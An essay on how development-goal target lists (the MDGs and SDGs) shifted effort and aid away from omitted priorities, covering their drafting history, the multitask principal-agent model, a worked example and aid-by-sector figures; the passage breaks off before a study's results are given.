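# How target lists draw effort away from what they omit: the record of the global development goals and its lessons for AI training

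## Why a list of targets shifts effort away from what it leaves out

A target list is a set of named objectives used to judge or reward an agent, such as a government, an aid donor or an AI system in training. People write such lists to concentrate effort on a few things. The extra effort may come from cutting idleness or waste, which harms nobody, but it may also come from work on omitted items, which are things the list's writers value but left off.

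In 2001 the United Nations published eight development goals, one of which was universal primary education. The United Nations' *Official list of MDGs*, as it stood in January 2008, gives three statistics for that goal: enrolment in primary school, the proportion of first-grade pupils who reach the last primary grade, and literacy among 15- to 24-year-olds. No statistic on the list counts secondary school places. Secondary schooling appears only under gender equality, as a ratio of girls to boys, so a country that closed half of its secondary schools could still have a perfect ratio. An education minister in a poor country with a fixed number of teachers could therefore improve the country's standing by moving some of them from secondary to primary schools, and the international figures would show the gain but not the loss. The list allowed this even though the governments behind it plainly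 cared about secondary schooling, since they wanted girls to have an equal share of it.

### Goals, targets and indicators

The eight goals are the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs), which grew out of a declaration that the UN General Assembly approved in September 2000. They were due by 2015 and covered poverty and hunger, primary education, gender equality, child mortality, maternal health, HIV/AIDS and other diseases, the environment, and a "global partnership" on aid, trade and debt. In 2015 all 193 UN member states adopted a successor list, the 17 Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), due by 2030. According to the United Nations' *Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026*, 36 per cent of the 139 targets with trend data are on track or making moderate progress, 49 per cent are progressing too slowly and 15 per cent have slipped below their 2015 starting point.

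Both lists have three levels. A goal is a broad aim, a target is a dated objective under it, and an indicator is a statistic officials use to track the objective. Goal 4 of the MDGs, for example, was to reduce child mortality. Its one target was to cut the death rate of children under five by two thirds between 1990 and 2015, and its indicators were that death rate, the infant death rate and the proportion of one-year-olds vaccinated against measles.

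The MDGs began with 18 targets and 48 indicators, according to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) page *Goals, targets and indicators*. The 2008 version has 21 targets and 60 indicators. The SDGs have 169 targets and, according to the United Nations' *SDG Indicators* page, 234 separate indicators. *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026), a review by the UN's expert group on the indicators (IAEG-SDGs), estimates that only about 30 per cent of SDG targets include a number to reach, so many of them leave open how much progress would be enough.

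An item can drop out at the level of goals, targets or indicators. Secondary school places dropped out when the goal became primary education rather than education in general. A target under Goal 8 includes a commitment to good governance, but none of that goal's 16 indicators measures it. An item that has a target but no indicator is effectively on the list only if governments and donors respond to the target's wording rather than to the indicators.

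The UN could not fine a government for missing a target, but *The Millennium Development Goals and Education* (Bisbee, Hollyer and colleagues, 2019) describes several other ways the list could change what governments did. Donors and lenders could favour countries that made progress, citizens could learn from the figures how well their government was doing, and leaders could come to define success by the goals. The list was meant to shift effort. The UN Secretary-General's report that laid out the goals in 2001 asked for a small number of clear numerical targets that would "help to trigger action", and the statisticians of the IAEG-SDGs now conclude that indicators "guide attention". An objection to the list therefore has to be about where the effort came from and what it would have been worth there.

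### Faking, poor indicators and neglect

Complaints about targets often lump together faults that have little in common, one of which is faking results. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, cite a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave students the answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Scores obtained this way don't measure what the students have learned.

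A list can also use a poor indicator for an aim it does include. The MDGs included a target on "safe drinking water", but its indicator was the proportion of people using an "improved" source. That indicator covers the type of pipe or well but not what is in the water, so the figure can mislead even when everyone involved is honest.

A list of targets can lead people to neglect what it omits even when they act honestly and the statistics are sound. Bisbee and colleagues cite research by Fuller and Ladd on American elementary schools under No Child Left Behind, a law that judged schools by test results in certain grades. The schools moved their better teachers from the lower grades, which the law did not require anyone to test, to the higher grades, where results counted. The test scores may all have been accurate and fair measures of what the older children learned, but the younger children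 were worse off.

Audits catch faking and better statistics fix poor indicators, but neither helps what is not on the list. They may even worsen its neglect, since a more trustworthy number attracts more effort. Bisbee and colleagues argue that the precision that made the MDGs useful for holding governments to account also made them prone to draw effort from elsewhere, and that vaguer goals would have diverted less effort but probably had less effect overall.

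A poor indicator is not always easy to distinguish from an omission. If a child attends school but learns little, enrolment may have been a poor indicator of education, or the list may have left out learning. The MDG target was only that children complete a full course of primary schooling, so the list mostly omitted learning, with youth literacy as a partial exception.

Goodhart's law and Campbell's law describe related problems. Goodhart's law, quoted in its original form in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), is that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Campbell's law is that the more heavily people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it should monitor. Both laws concern what happens to the measured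 number, but an omitted item can suffer badly even while that number stays accurate and informative.

### The multitask model

Researchers on the development goals explain neglect with a theory from Holmstrom and Milgrom, which others have since applied to AI systems. The theory concerns a principal, such as an employer, and an agent who must divide effort among several tasks, or among several aspects of one task. The principal benefits from all the tasks but can observe performance on only some of them, and those with error, so any reward has to depend on the observable ones. A reward therefore affects both how hard the agent works and which tasks the agent works on.

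"Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) uses as its running example a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the narrow skills on the test. Under the paper's model, the two sides could both be right.

How much the shift matters depends on whether the tasks compete for effort or help one another. Suppose that an employer can measure the teaching of basic skills (task 1) but cannot measure the teaching of higher-order thinking (task 2). If the teacher does some of each, the best commission rate on task 1 is

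α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·σ₁²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly further effort on each task becomes harder for the teacher as they do more of it. C₁₂ is how much work on one task makes further work on the other harder. r is how much the teacher dislikes risk, and σ₁² is the size of the error in the test.

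When C₁₂ is positive, the tasks compete for the agent's effort. The second term in the numerator then lowers the best commission, because rewarding basic skills draws effort away from higher-order thinking. If the tasks compete strongly enough, the best commission is zero or negative, which can happen even when the test is perfectly accurate. When C₁₂ is negative, the tasks help one another, as they would if preparing a good lesson in one made the other easier to teach, and the best commission is higher than it would be for basic skills alone. This increase occurs only if work on one task makes the other easier for the agent. Holmstrom and Milgrom find no similar effect when the two results are merely worth more to the employer in combination.

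Their most striking result is that paying no bonus can work better than paying one of any size. Suppose a homeowner hires a contractor and can check whether the work finishes on time, but cannot measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The job is worthless if the contractor takes none of this care. The contractor will do a certain amount of work for a flat fee and does not mind how to divide it, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible mix and get it. But if the homeowner adds even a small bonus for punctuality, the contractor can earn more by moving time from care to punctuality, and so spends all of it on punctuality. The best contract therefore contains no bonus, even for a contractor who is indifferent to risk.

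The conclusion is this stark because it rests on three strong assumptions: the agent will work up to a point without incentives, the tasks are perfect substitutes from the agent's point of view, and the unmeasured task is indispensable. Under milder assumptions, such as those behind the formula, competition between tasks makes the best incentive weaker but doesn't necessarily remove it. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that the principal can sometimes avoid the problem by giving the easily measured tasks to one agent with strong incentives and the rest to another with weak ones. A finance ministry that has to fund both primary and secondary schools can't split the work this way.

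Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence came from firms. Makers of electronic components tended to employ their own sales staff where individual sales were hard to measure, and to use independent representatives elsewhere. Fast-food franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives on sales or profit. These patterns fit the theory, but they concern how firms write contracts. They do not show how much an unmeasured task loses when a measured one is rewarded, and they have no direct bearing on governments. Holmstrom and Milgrom also note that the simpler version of their model, which produces the contractor result, assumes that all tasks are equal substitutes. Whether two public services compete has to be checked case by case.

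Bisbee and colleagues adapted the argument to governments. In their model, a leader divides a budget between primary schooling, secondary schooling and private favours to supporters, and keeps whatever is left. The leader must keep enough supporters content to stay in office. They model the MDGs as a reward for raising primary schooling to a target level. If the country already meets the target, nothing changes. If the target is out of reach, the leader ignores it. Otherwise, the leader raises primary schooling exactly to the target, and secondary schooling falls.

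The fall happens because the extra primary schooling pleases supporters, so the leader can keep their support with less of everything else, and not just because money runs out. In the model, the effect is also more likely where a government answers to fewer people, because such governments provide less schooling to begin with and have further to go. Bisbee and colleagues acknowledge that the formal model leaves out an offsetting force, since children who finish primary school become candidates for secondary school. They think substitution outweighs this force only if the link between primary and secondary schooling is not too strong.

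### A worked example

Suppose an agent splits ten units of effort between a listed item and an omitted one, and the true worth of the result is √L + √O, where L and O are the units that go to each. The square roots represent diminishing returns, so the first unit on either item adds 1 to the worth, the fifth adds 0.24 and the tenth adds 0.16. Since the items matter equally, the best split is 5 and 5, with a worth of 4.47.

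Suppose the list leads the agent to give O half its proper weight, so that the agent maximises √L + ½√O. The agent shifts effort until one more unit would bring the same reward whether it went to L or O, which happens when O gets a quarter as much effort as L. In general, if the omitted item has weight w, then O = w²·L. Halving the weight from 1 to ½ therefore cuts O's share of the total effort from a half to a fifth.

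| Effort available | Weight on O | Effort on L | Effort on O | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | full | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 10 | half | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | none | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
| 30 | full | 15 | 15 | 7.75 |
| 30 | half | 24 | 6 | 7.35 |

At half weight, O loses three of its five units, but total worth drops by only about 5 per cent because L's gain in worth offsets most of O's loss. That figure understates the loss to anyone who depends on O in particular. At zero weight, total worth drops by 29 per cent. The last units to leave O are the most valuable, so an agent that cares a little about O is far better than one that does not care at all.

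A list may also make the agent work harder, which is usually why people write one. If the agent gave O half weight, it would need 11.1 units of effort to produce a true worth of 4.47 again, so a list that raised total effort by more than a ninth would do more good than harm. If the agent ignored O completely, total effort would have to double to reach the same worth.

Spillovers from L to O reduce the harm done by neglecting O. Suppose that every four units spent on L do as much for O as one unit spent on O directly, as primary schools might do for secondary schools by supplying them with pupils. The best achievable worth is then 4.83, and an agent that ignores O completely still reaches 4.74. Total neglect now reduces the worth achieved by about 2 per cent, compared with 29 per cent before. The loss therefore depends heavily on how much the omitted item gains from work on the listed one,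 which the list itself does not show.

### Displacement and relative neglect

In the last row of the table, the budget has grown to 30 and the agent still gives O, the omitted item, half weight. O gets 6 units, up from 5 at the outset, so a minister could truthfully report that provision for it had gone up. An agent that weighed the items properly would have given O 15 units.

A list can disadvantage an omitted item in two ways. *Displacement* means that the item gets less than it did before the list existed. *Relative neglect* means that it gets less than it would have without the list, even if it gets more than before. When the budget stays at ten and O falls from 5 to 2, both occur. When the budget rises to 30, O's one-fifth share is 6, so there is no displacement, but there may be severe relative neglect. Displacement stops in this example at a budget of 25, where O's share is exactly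 5. When aid or tax revenue is growing fast, a list could therefore distort priorities heavily even if every omitted item gets at least as much as before.

Whether there is relative neglect at a budget of 30 depends on why the budget grew. Suppose the agent would have split its budget evenly without the list. If the budget would have reached 30 anyway, O would have received 15 units instead of 6, so it has lost nine because of the list. But a list can also attract money. If the budget would have stayed at 10 without the list, O would have received 5 units, so it has gained one. O is worse off with the list only if the budget would otherwise have been more than 12. These comparisons are with the allocation that would have happened without the list, and it is easy to slip into comparing with an ideal allocation instead.

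Neither word implies that the world is worse off. The example began from the best split, but real governments seldom start there. Bisbee and colleagues note that a government free of outside pressure may favour the public services that a narrow elite values most. If such a government had been giving 8 units to O and 2 to L, a list that brought the split to 5 and 5 would have displaced O and raised total worth from 4.24 to 4.47.

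Showing that a list displaced effort requires a before-and-after comparison, using data on the omitted item alone that start well before the list. The data can measure money, staff or results, but the choice matters because spillovers from work on the listed items can improve results for the omitted one even as its funding falls. A gap between the listed and omitted items is not enough to show displacement. Bisbee and colleagues concede this about the gap between primary and secondary enrolment, which widens whether secondary enrolment falls or primary enrolment surges. Even a real fall in the omitted item after 2001 could have had another cause, such as a recession or a war.

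Suitable data series are scarce, partly because the list influences what gets measured. Ten years ago, data were missing for half of the SDG indicators, and the United Nations reports that its database now covers nearly all of them. There is no similar push to collect data on things that no list includes.

To show relative neglect, researchers must estimate what the omitted item would have received without the list. A before-and-after comparison alone cannot provide that estimate. The MDGs applied to every UN member at the same time, so there is no unaffected group of countries to compare with. Researchers can project earlier trends forward, which assumes that those trends would have continued. They can compare a listed item with a similar unlisted one, which assumes that the two would otherwise have moved together and that the list did not affect the unlisted one. They can also compare countries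 where the list had more influence with countries where it had less, which assumes that the countries did not differ in any other way that affected the outcome.

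## 1990 to 2001: How broad agendas were cut down to eight goals

The MDGs took most of their content from United Nations conferences in the 1990s. Governments met in 1990 at Jomtien, Thailand, on education and in New York on children. They met in Cairo in 1994 on population. In 1995 they met in Copenhagen on social development and in Beijing on women, and in 1996 they met in Istanbul on cities and in Rome on food. Each meeting produced a declaration and a plan of action. According to Hulme (2009), *The Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)*, a history that draws on interviews with participants, ministers often announced a grand goal, did not pursue it systematically, and at the next conference agreed to the same goal or a smaller one for a later date.

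The 1990 children's summit went better. It set specific goals for child and maternal deaths, primary schooling, malnutrition and water. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, then pressed governments to act on these goals. About 155 countries submitted national plans, and more than 100 ran surveys to monitor progress.

### The donors' list of 1996

The OECD's Development Assistance Committee, a group of aid donors, was the first body to cut the conference agendas down to a short list. Aid had been shrinking as a share of donors' national income, and the committee's ministers wanted something that voters at home would understand and support. A small working group had junior staff compile the UN declarations, then argued over what to keep.

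According to Hulme, Britain and Japan wanted a single goal on income poverty. The American delegates objected that "poverty" did not appeal to the US public, and preferred concrete aims such as getting children into school. A longer list would also win over more campaign groups, since most would find their own cause on it. The group settled on a list headed by income poverty. Japan bargained the gender goal from Beijing down to a single target, on education. The group also left out the "20/20" pledge from Copenhagen, under which poor countries would spend 20 per cent of their budgets, and donors 20 per cent of their aid, on basic social services. Hulme could not establish why, although British officials disliked fixing one share for every country.

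The donors published the result in May 1996 as the International Development Goals. The list included reproductive health, but it set no targets for rich countries.

### The Declaration and the merger of the two lists

The UN was meanwhile preparing its own goals for a summit in September 2000. Secretary-General Kofi Annan's draft, published that April, left out reproductive health and even the reduction of maternal and child deaths. Hulme attributes the omission of reproductive health and maternal deaths to an alliance of the Vatican, a few conservative Islamic governments and conservative Christian groups in North America, who suspected that a maternal mortality goal was a covert way to promote reproductive rights. The main bloc of developing countries preferred positions that would not offend its most conservative members, so a handful of governments could block a goal. Over the summer,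 UN agencies, the World Bank and women's health campaigners got maternal and child deaths back into the goals, but reproductive health was still left out.

The Millennium Declaration divided its development commitments between two paragraphs. Those in paragraph 19 would go forward to a plan of action, while those in paragraph 20 had the summit's approval but a lower priority. Gender equality, decent work for young people and access to new technology were all in paragraph 20.

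After the summit there were two competing lists of goals, and the officials responsible for them feared looking foolish. At a World Bank meeting in Washington in March 2001, Colin Bradford, who had helped to draw up the donors' goals, left the room to photocopy a handwritten table showing how easily the two lists could be combined. A group from the UN, the World Bank, the IMF and the OECD then combined them. The United Nations (2001) published the new list that September, as a four-page annex to a "road map" for carrying out the Declaration. Gender equality became a full goal again, but its only target was still for education. The list also included a goal for rich countries, the "global partnership", which had hardly any deadlines.

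### The data requirement

Jan Vandemoortele, a UN official who co-chaired the group, writes in *The MDG Story* (Vandemoortele, 2011) that, with some exceptions, it admitted only targets "with agreed indicators and with robust data". He gives this as the reason why the quality of education, the affordability of water, good governance, and civil and political rights are missing. *The Power of Numbers* (Fukuda-Parr, Yamin and Greenstein, 2013), which brings together 11 studies of individual goals and targets, lists further commitments in the Declaration that disappeared at this stage: democracy, inclusive politics, media freedom, the rights of minorities and migrants, and action against violence against women.

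The data rule probably explains less of this than either account suggests. The group worked mainly from the Declaration's section on development and poverty. Human rights and democracy were in a separate section, so those commitments were at a disadvantage before anyone considered whether there was data to measure them.

The group also applied the rule unevenly. It kept a target to improve the lives of 100 million slum dwellers, although Vandemoortele points out that there was no accepted definition of a slum dweller. He blames the influence of UN agencies defending their own subjects. Maternal health became a goal even though, according to the road map itself, there were no reliable data where the problem was thought to be worst. Reproductive health was left out, yet the group used the rate of contraceptive use as an indicator for HIV/AIDS, so it cannot have thought that family planning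 was impossible to measure.

Vandemoortele and Hulme disagree about when reproductive health was lost because they start from different documents. Vandemoortele starts from the Declaration, which never mentioned it, so he says it cannot have disappeared in the final negotiations. Hulme starts from the donors' list, which did mention it and was one of the two lists being merged.

Even a loosely applied data requirement favours subjects that already get attention. Governments and agencies pay for statistics on what they are trying to change, so a subject that nobody funds tends to have no surveys, and without surveys it cannot qualify for a target. Without a target, governments and agencies have less reason to start collecting data. Child survival benefited from the same loop. After the 1990 summit, UNICEF and the World Health Organization began household surveys to track the summit's goals,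 and these surveys became a basis for monitoring the MDGs. OECD statisticians had also spent about five years developing indicators for the donors' goals. As a result, data on the subjects of earlier lists were already available for the 2001 negotiations.

Some gaps in data may also be deliberate, according to Langford and Winkler, who wrote the study of the water target (cited in Fukuda-Parr and colleagues). A government that harasses journalists, for instance, has little reason to count the cases. Langford and Winkler conclude that leaving out a subject for lack of data makes its neglect worse, and that goals could instead be used to get the data collected.

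Vandemoortele replies that listing a subject does not necessarily improve its statistics. Income poverty was central to the MDGs, yet in 2008 the World Bank revised its count of poor people upwards by more than 400 million. One research team estimated 535,900 maternal deaths for 2005 and another estimated 342,900 for 2008, using mostly the same sources. These examples are good reason for caution about subjects that are hard to define or observe, but they are less relevant to subjects that are easy enough to count but that nobody has counted. For those subjects, the surveys after 1990 and the later growth of the SDG database support Langford and Winkler.

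### What survived

The table compares six conference agendas, mostly as Fukuda-Parr and colleagues summarise them, with the list of 2001.

| Subject | What the agenda held | What the 2001 list kept |
|---|---|---|
| Education (Jomtien, 1990) | Quality, early childhood, adult literacy, secondary schooling, marginalised groups | Completion of primary school |
| Gender (Beijing, 1995) | A 13-point platform | Equal numbers of girls and boys in education; indicators on women's paid jobs and seats in parliament |
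| Reproductive health (Cairo, 1994) | Sexual and reproductive health and rights, including family planning | Fewer maternal deaths; contraceptive use as an HIV/AIDS indicator |
| Hunger (Rome, 1996) | Half as many hungry people; support for small farms, nutrition programmes, safety nets, women's empowerment | Half the proportion of hungry people, tracked by child weight and calorie intake |
| Employment (Copenhagen, 1995) | Job creation as one of three main themes | Strategies for youth employment, tracked by youth unemployment |
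| Cities (Istanbul, 1996) | Economic, social, environmental and governance aims | Better lives for 100 million slum dwellers, tracked by sanitation and secure tenure |

Fukuda-Parr and colleagues count 12 of the 13 Beijing points as sidelined by the MDGs. The goals included indicators for women's jobs and parliamentary seats but set no target for how far either should rise. Indicators without targets are easy to ignore. Inequality also had only an indicator, the poorest fifth's share of national consumption, which was listed under the poverty goal. Vandemoortele complains that monitoring reports seldom gave the figure.

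The right-hand column could be amended, and governments added a reproductive health target in 2007. The middle column lists promises, some of which governments had done little to keep. The list's omissions are therefore a poor guide to how much money or effort the omitted subjects later lost.

### Halving a proportion, starting from 1990

Some items stayed on the list but became easier to achieve. At the 1996 food summit in Rome, governments had promised to halve the number of undernourished people, to no more than 420 million, by 2015. The MDG target was to halve the proportion of people who suffer from hunger, which requires a smaller fall in their number when the population is growing. World population grew by roughly 40 per cent between 1990 and 2015, so the number of hungry people needed to fall by only about 30 per cent. Starting from 840 million, the target would allow about 588 million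 hungry people instead of 420 million.

The drinking water target also became easier. The children's summit had called for universal access to safe water, but the target in the Declaration and the MDGs was only to halve the proportion of people without it.

Governments at the 2000 summit disagreed about how ambitious to be, and according to Vandemoortele they hid the disagreement by setting targets for 2015 without giving a starting date. He says the expert group chose 1990 because most of the targets came from conferences that had used that year, and because halving poverty or hunger in the 15 years from 2000 looked unrealistic. Progress already made in the 1990s therefore counted towards the goals.

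The Declaration promised to cut child deaths by two thirds from "current rates", which meant those of 2000, but the MDGs measured the cut from 1990. The road map gives rates of 94 deaths per 1,000 live births in 1990 and 81 in 2000, so the earlier baseline raised the rate allowed in 2015 from 27 to about 31. It also lowered the annual fall required between 2000 and 2015 from about 7.1 per cent to about 6.1 per cent. Vandemoortele maintains that the group took its targets word for word from the Declaration and had no authority to alter them, but the change of baseline was an alteration. The water target was also altered. In the Declaration it covered people unable "to reach or to afford" safe water, and in the MDGs it no longer mentioned cost.

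The targets could still be very hard for individual countries to meet. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues cite an estimate by Clemens and colleagues that, to halve poverty, the average African country would need income per person to grow by 7 per cent a year for 15 years, a rate only five countries had sustained over the 15 years before the MDGs.

### A benchmark or a plan

The effect of the omissions depended on how people used the list. The stated purpose of the 2001 consultations was to "harmonize reporting" on the two earlier sets of goals, and a United Nations resolution then asked the Secretary-General for regular reports on progress. If officials had used the list only to share information about progress, the omissions would have done limited harm.

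By 2005, UN documents used the MDGs as national planning targets. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues cite Annan's report of that year, in which he wanted countries with existing poverty strategies to revise them to fit the goals. The UN Millennium Project, led by the economist Jeffrey Sachs, also recommended national strategies aimed at meeting the MDG targets.

Vandemoortele regards this as misuse. He argues that the targets were extrapolated from global trends, and that if every country met them, the world would do better than the Declaration had asked. Governments were supposed to adapt them to their own circumstances. Hulme records that Vandemoortele and other UN staff thought it "crazy" at the time when the Millennium Project gave every developing country the same targets. Vandemoortele also didn't think the list had to name everything that mattered, since anyone who wanted roads could point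 out that children need them to get to school.

The original documents only partly support this defence. In the road map, the Secretary-General had already called it "crucial" that the MDGs become national goals, and UN News' *UN report sets out 'road map' for implementing Millennium Summit goals* (2001) repeated the line on the day of publication. The annex also gave "national and international priority-setting" as a reason to keep the list short. Neither passage requires every country to adopt identical numbers, but both give the goals a role well beyond reporting.

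In *MDG Strengths as Weaknesses*, an essay for the development think tank ECDPM, Sakiko Fukuda-Parr replies to Vandemoortele that the qualities that made the goals good for rallying support made them bad for planning. A short list is easy to remember but leaves out most of what a ministry has to do, and a goal of universal primary enrolment is little help to a country that has already reached it. Both think people should not have used the goals as a plan, but she puts part of the blame on their design and he does not. Vandemoortele weakens his own defence of the design when he writes that global targets owe part of their power to being numerical and that league tables have led to policy reforms. Governments were likely to plan around a list designed to have that effect.

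Britain's aid ministry had also set a clear precedent. From 1997, under Clare Short, it expected staff to justify whatever they funded by showing how it contributed to the donors' 1996 goals. Hulme, who worked with the ministry at the time, recalls encountering this expectation at head office, in Bangladesh and in Kenya.

Developing countries did much the same with the MDGs. *Are the MDGs Priority in Development Strategies and Aid Programmes?* (Fukuda-Parr 2008) examined 22 national poverty strategies, which governments used in negotiating with donors. Most adopted MDG targets as planning targets without adapting them to local conditions, and often without a coherent plan for reaching them. Almost all gave priority to income poverty, basic education and health. Hunger was among the subjects they neglected most, although it had been in the MDGs from the start.

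## 2001 to 2015: Where aid money went, and the amendment of 2007

Aid is the easiest place to look for a shift in effort, because donors were reporting what they promised to each sector long before 2001. It is also where a shift was most likely. According to Fukuda-Parr and colleagues, Michael Doyle, who wrote the road map that introduced the MDGs, wanted a package that donors would treat as their own.

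### Aid by sector, before and after

Fukuda-Parr and colleagues compared average annual aid in three periods: 1995 to 2000, 2001 to 2006, and 2007 to 2011. Their figures cover aid given directly to other countries by members of the OECD's donor committee, not aid from bodies such as the World Bank. The figures count commitments, which donors record in full in the year they make them, regardless of when the money arrives. They include only aid assigned to a sector, which excludes debt relief and emergency aid.

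This sector aid grew by a factor of 2.24 between the first period and the last. The right-hand column of the table shows what each item would have received in 2007 to 2011 if its aid had grown at the same rate.

| Yearly average, $ million at 2011 prices | 1995–2000 | 2001–2006 | 2007–2011 | 2007–2011 at the average growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases | 410 | 2,138 | 5,717 | 920 |
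| Other health | 2,306 | 4,116 | 5,334 | 5,173 |
| Education | 3,646 | 7,382 | 9,621 | 8,179 |
| Water and sanitation | 3,559 | 3,800 | 5,885 | 7,983 |
| Remaining social sectors | 5,920 | 13,260 | 19,675 | 13,281 |
| Economic infrastructure | 11,844 | 11,517 | 18,192 | 26,569 |
| Agriculture | 2,760 | 2,828 | 4,582 | 6,191 |
| of which food crops | 161 | 101 | 245 | 362 |

Aid for HIV control rose fourteenfold. The share of sector aid going to economic infrastructure, which includes transport and energy, fell from 32 per cent to 21 per cent and then stayed at about that level. Donors seem to have moved money from roads and power stations to clinics and schools because the goals included health and education but not roads.

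Water does not fit this reading, because its share fell from 10 per cent to 7 per cent even though it had its own target. The World Bank's *Aid Architecture* (2008) found a similar fall in water and sanitation's share of social-sector aid, from 21 per cent in the 1990s to about 11 per cent in 2002–2006.

The "remaining social sectors" do not fit either. Annual social-sector aid rose by $14.9 billion between the first two periods, and education, health, HIV and water account for only about half of the increase. The other $7.3 billion went to categories that Fukuda-Parr and colleagues do not list separately. The breakdown of 2004 commitments in the OECD's *Development Aid at a Glance* (2006) suggests that the largest of these was "government and civil society", which covers areas such as public administration, courts and elections. It received 12.3 per cent of all aid from the committee's member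 countries, compared with 9.5 per cent for education and 4.5 per cent for health. It received 21.3 per cent of American aid.

Government and civil society received 19 per cent of social-sector aid in the 1990s and 24 per cent in 2002 to 2006, according to the World Bank. If those percentages also held for the donors in the table, annual aid to this category rose by about $4.4 billion, or three fifths of the missing $7.3 billion.

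Donors greatly increased their spending on governance even though the MDGs had no indicator for it, most likely because of war. According to the OECD, donors committed $3.8 billion to social sectors in Iraq in 2004, about a tenth of the world total, and only about $0.6 billion of it was for education and health.

Even within education, health and water, much of the money went to services that the goals did not name. *Sectoral Aid Priorities* (Thiele, Nunnenkamp and Dreher, 2006) reports that the social sectors' share of total aid from all donors rose by 13.8 percentage points between 1990–1992 and 2002–2004. Basic education, basic health, and basic water and sanitation together contributed 3.4 of those points, and population programmes, which include much of the spending on HIV, contributed another 2.1. The categories that match the goals therefore account for about 40% of the rise.

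### An older trend

Donors were also moving aid away from infrastructure and farming before the MDGs existed. Thiele and colleagues put agriculture at 12.1 per cent of total aid in 1990 to 1992 and 4.4 per cent in 2002 to 2004. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues put it at 7.4 per cent of sector aid in 1995 to 2000, so its share of total aid must have been smaller. The two series cover different donors, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that more than half of the fall came before 2001.

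This doesn't entirely rule out an effect from target lists. The donors had published their own list in 1996, covering much the same subjects, so a list was already in place for most of the table's "before" period. The late 1990s were also a low point for aid. According to the World Bank, aid for core development programmes didn't pass its 1992 level until 2005, so some of the growth after 2001 was a recovery.

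### Which sectors lost out

No item in the table received less aid in 2007 to 2011 than in 1995 to 2000, so there was no lasting displacement. Two items received less for a time, in 2001 to 2006. Aid for economic infrastructure fell by 3 per cent, which is too small a change to mean much because a single large contract can move the average. Aid for food crops fell by 37 per cent, from $161 million to $101 million. The sum is small, but the fall is surprising because halving hunger was one of the original targets.

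Fukuda-Parr and colleagues call hunger and employment the "poor cousins" of income poverty, which was part of the same goal and got most of the attention. Donors could also address hunger through feeding programmes and food supplements, which improve the measured indicators sooner than helping small farms does. Aid for food crops later recovered to $245 million. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues attribute the renewed interest in hunger to the 2008 food crisis, not the goals.

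Relative neglect is harder to judge, because it depends on what donors would have done without the list. Had every sector kept its old share of the same growing total, infrastructure would have received $8.4 billion more a year in 2007 to 2011, water $2.1 billion more and agriculture $1.6 billion more. The figures for infrastructure and agriculture probably overstate the MDGs' effect, because both sectors' shares were already falling.

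It also assumes that aid would have grown as fast without the goals, which were partly meant to increase it. Infrastructure received $18.2 billion of the $83 billion in total sector aid. At its old share, it would have received the same amount from a total of $57 billion. So infrastructure lost money because of the goals only if sector aid would have exceeded $57 billion without them, and nobody can observe what that total would have been.

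Water was on the list, but it is the clearest case of a sector that fell behind, so being listed evidently did not secure a sector's share of aid money.

### HIV and the rest of health

At the level shown in the table, HIV spending did not displace other health spending, although people who worked on other health problems often complained that HIV was taking their money. HIV's share of combined spending on health and HIV rose from 15 per cent in the first period to 34 per cent and then 52 per cent. But spending on the rest of health also more than doubled, and over the whole period it grew slightly faster than sector aid in general.

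The change between the second and third periods, taken alone, gives more reason to think that HIV took some of the increase that other health programmes would have received. Other health aid grew by 30 per cent while sector aid grew by 54 per cent, which left other health aid about $1 billion a year below where average growth would have put it. HIV aid ended up $2.4 billion above where average growth would have put it. The figures don't show, however, that donors chose to fund HIV instead of other health programmes.

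There may also have been losses within the health budget. The World Bank cites an estimate that HIV's share of health funding more than doubled between 2000 and 2004, while primary care's share fell by almost half. Total spending on health and HIV in the table rose about 2.3 times between the first two periods, so even half its earlier share would have given primary care slightly more money than before. At most, then, primary care was neglected relative to other health spending. This could still have caused harm that spending figures would not show, in countries where the population was growing or where HIV programmes hired nurses away from ordinary clinics.

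Other evidence is less favourable to the complaint. *From Transforming Power to Counting Numbers* (Yamin and Boulanger 2013), a study of the maternal health goal, reports that aid for maternal, newborn and child health rose from $2.5 billion in 2000 to $4.0 billion in 2009. General support for countries' health sectors, the kind of aid that single-disease programmes are most often accused of crowding out, rose from $144 million to $1,234 million. Yamin and Boulanger maintain that donors still favoured narrow programmes, which may be so, but that is a complaint about how donors used a growing budget.

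Much of the new health money also came from new organisations, such as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which committed $813 million in 2004 according to the OECD. Some of this money would presumably not have gone to health at all without HIV, so that part was not taken from other health programmes.

The MDGs may not account for much of the HIV money. Nicoli Nattrass, who wrote the study of the disease goal that Fukuda-Parr and colleagues summarise, argues that HIV campaigning influenced the goals more than the goals influenced HIV funding. Activists had begun to raise money for HIV before the goals existed. Peter Piot, the head of the UN's AIDS programme, made sure that HIV was on the list and then used the list to raise more. A subject with strong advocates can gain both a target and a larger budget, even if the target adds little to the budget.

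### Whether donors followed the goals

If donors followed the goals, aid for each purpose should have gone to the countries furthest from the matching target. Thiele and colleagues tested this with data on aid to up to 140 countries from 2002 to 2004. They ranked the countries by need and by aid per person, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

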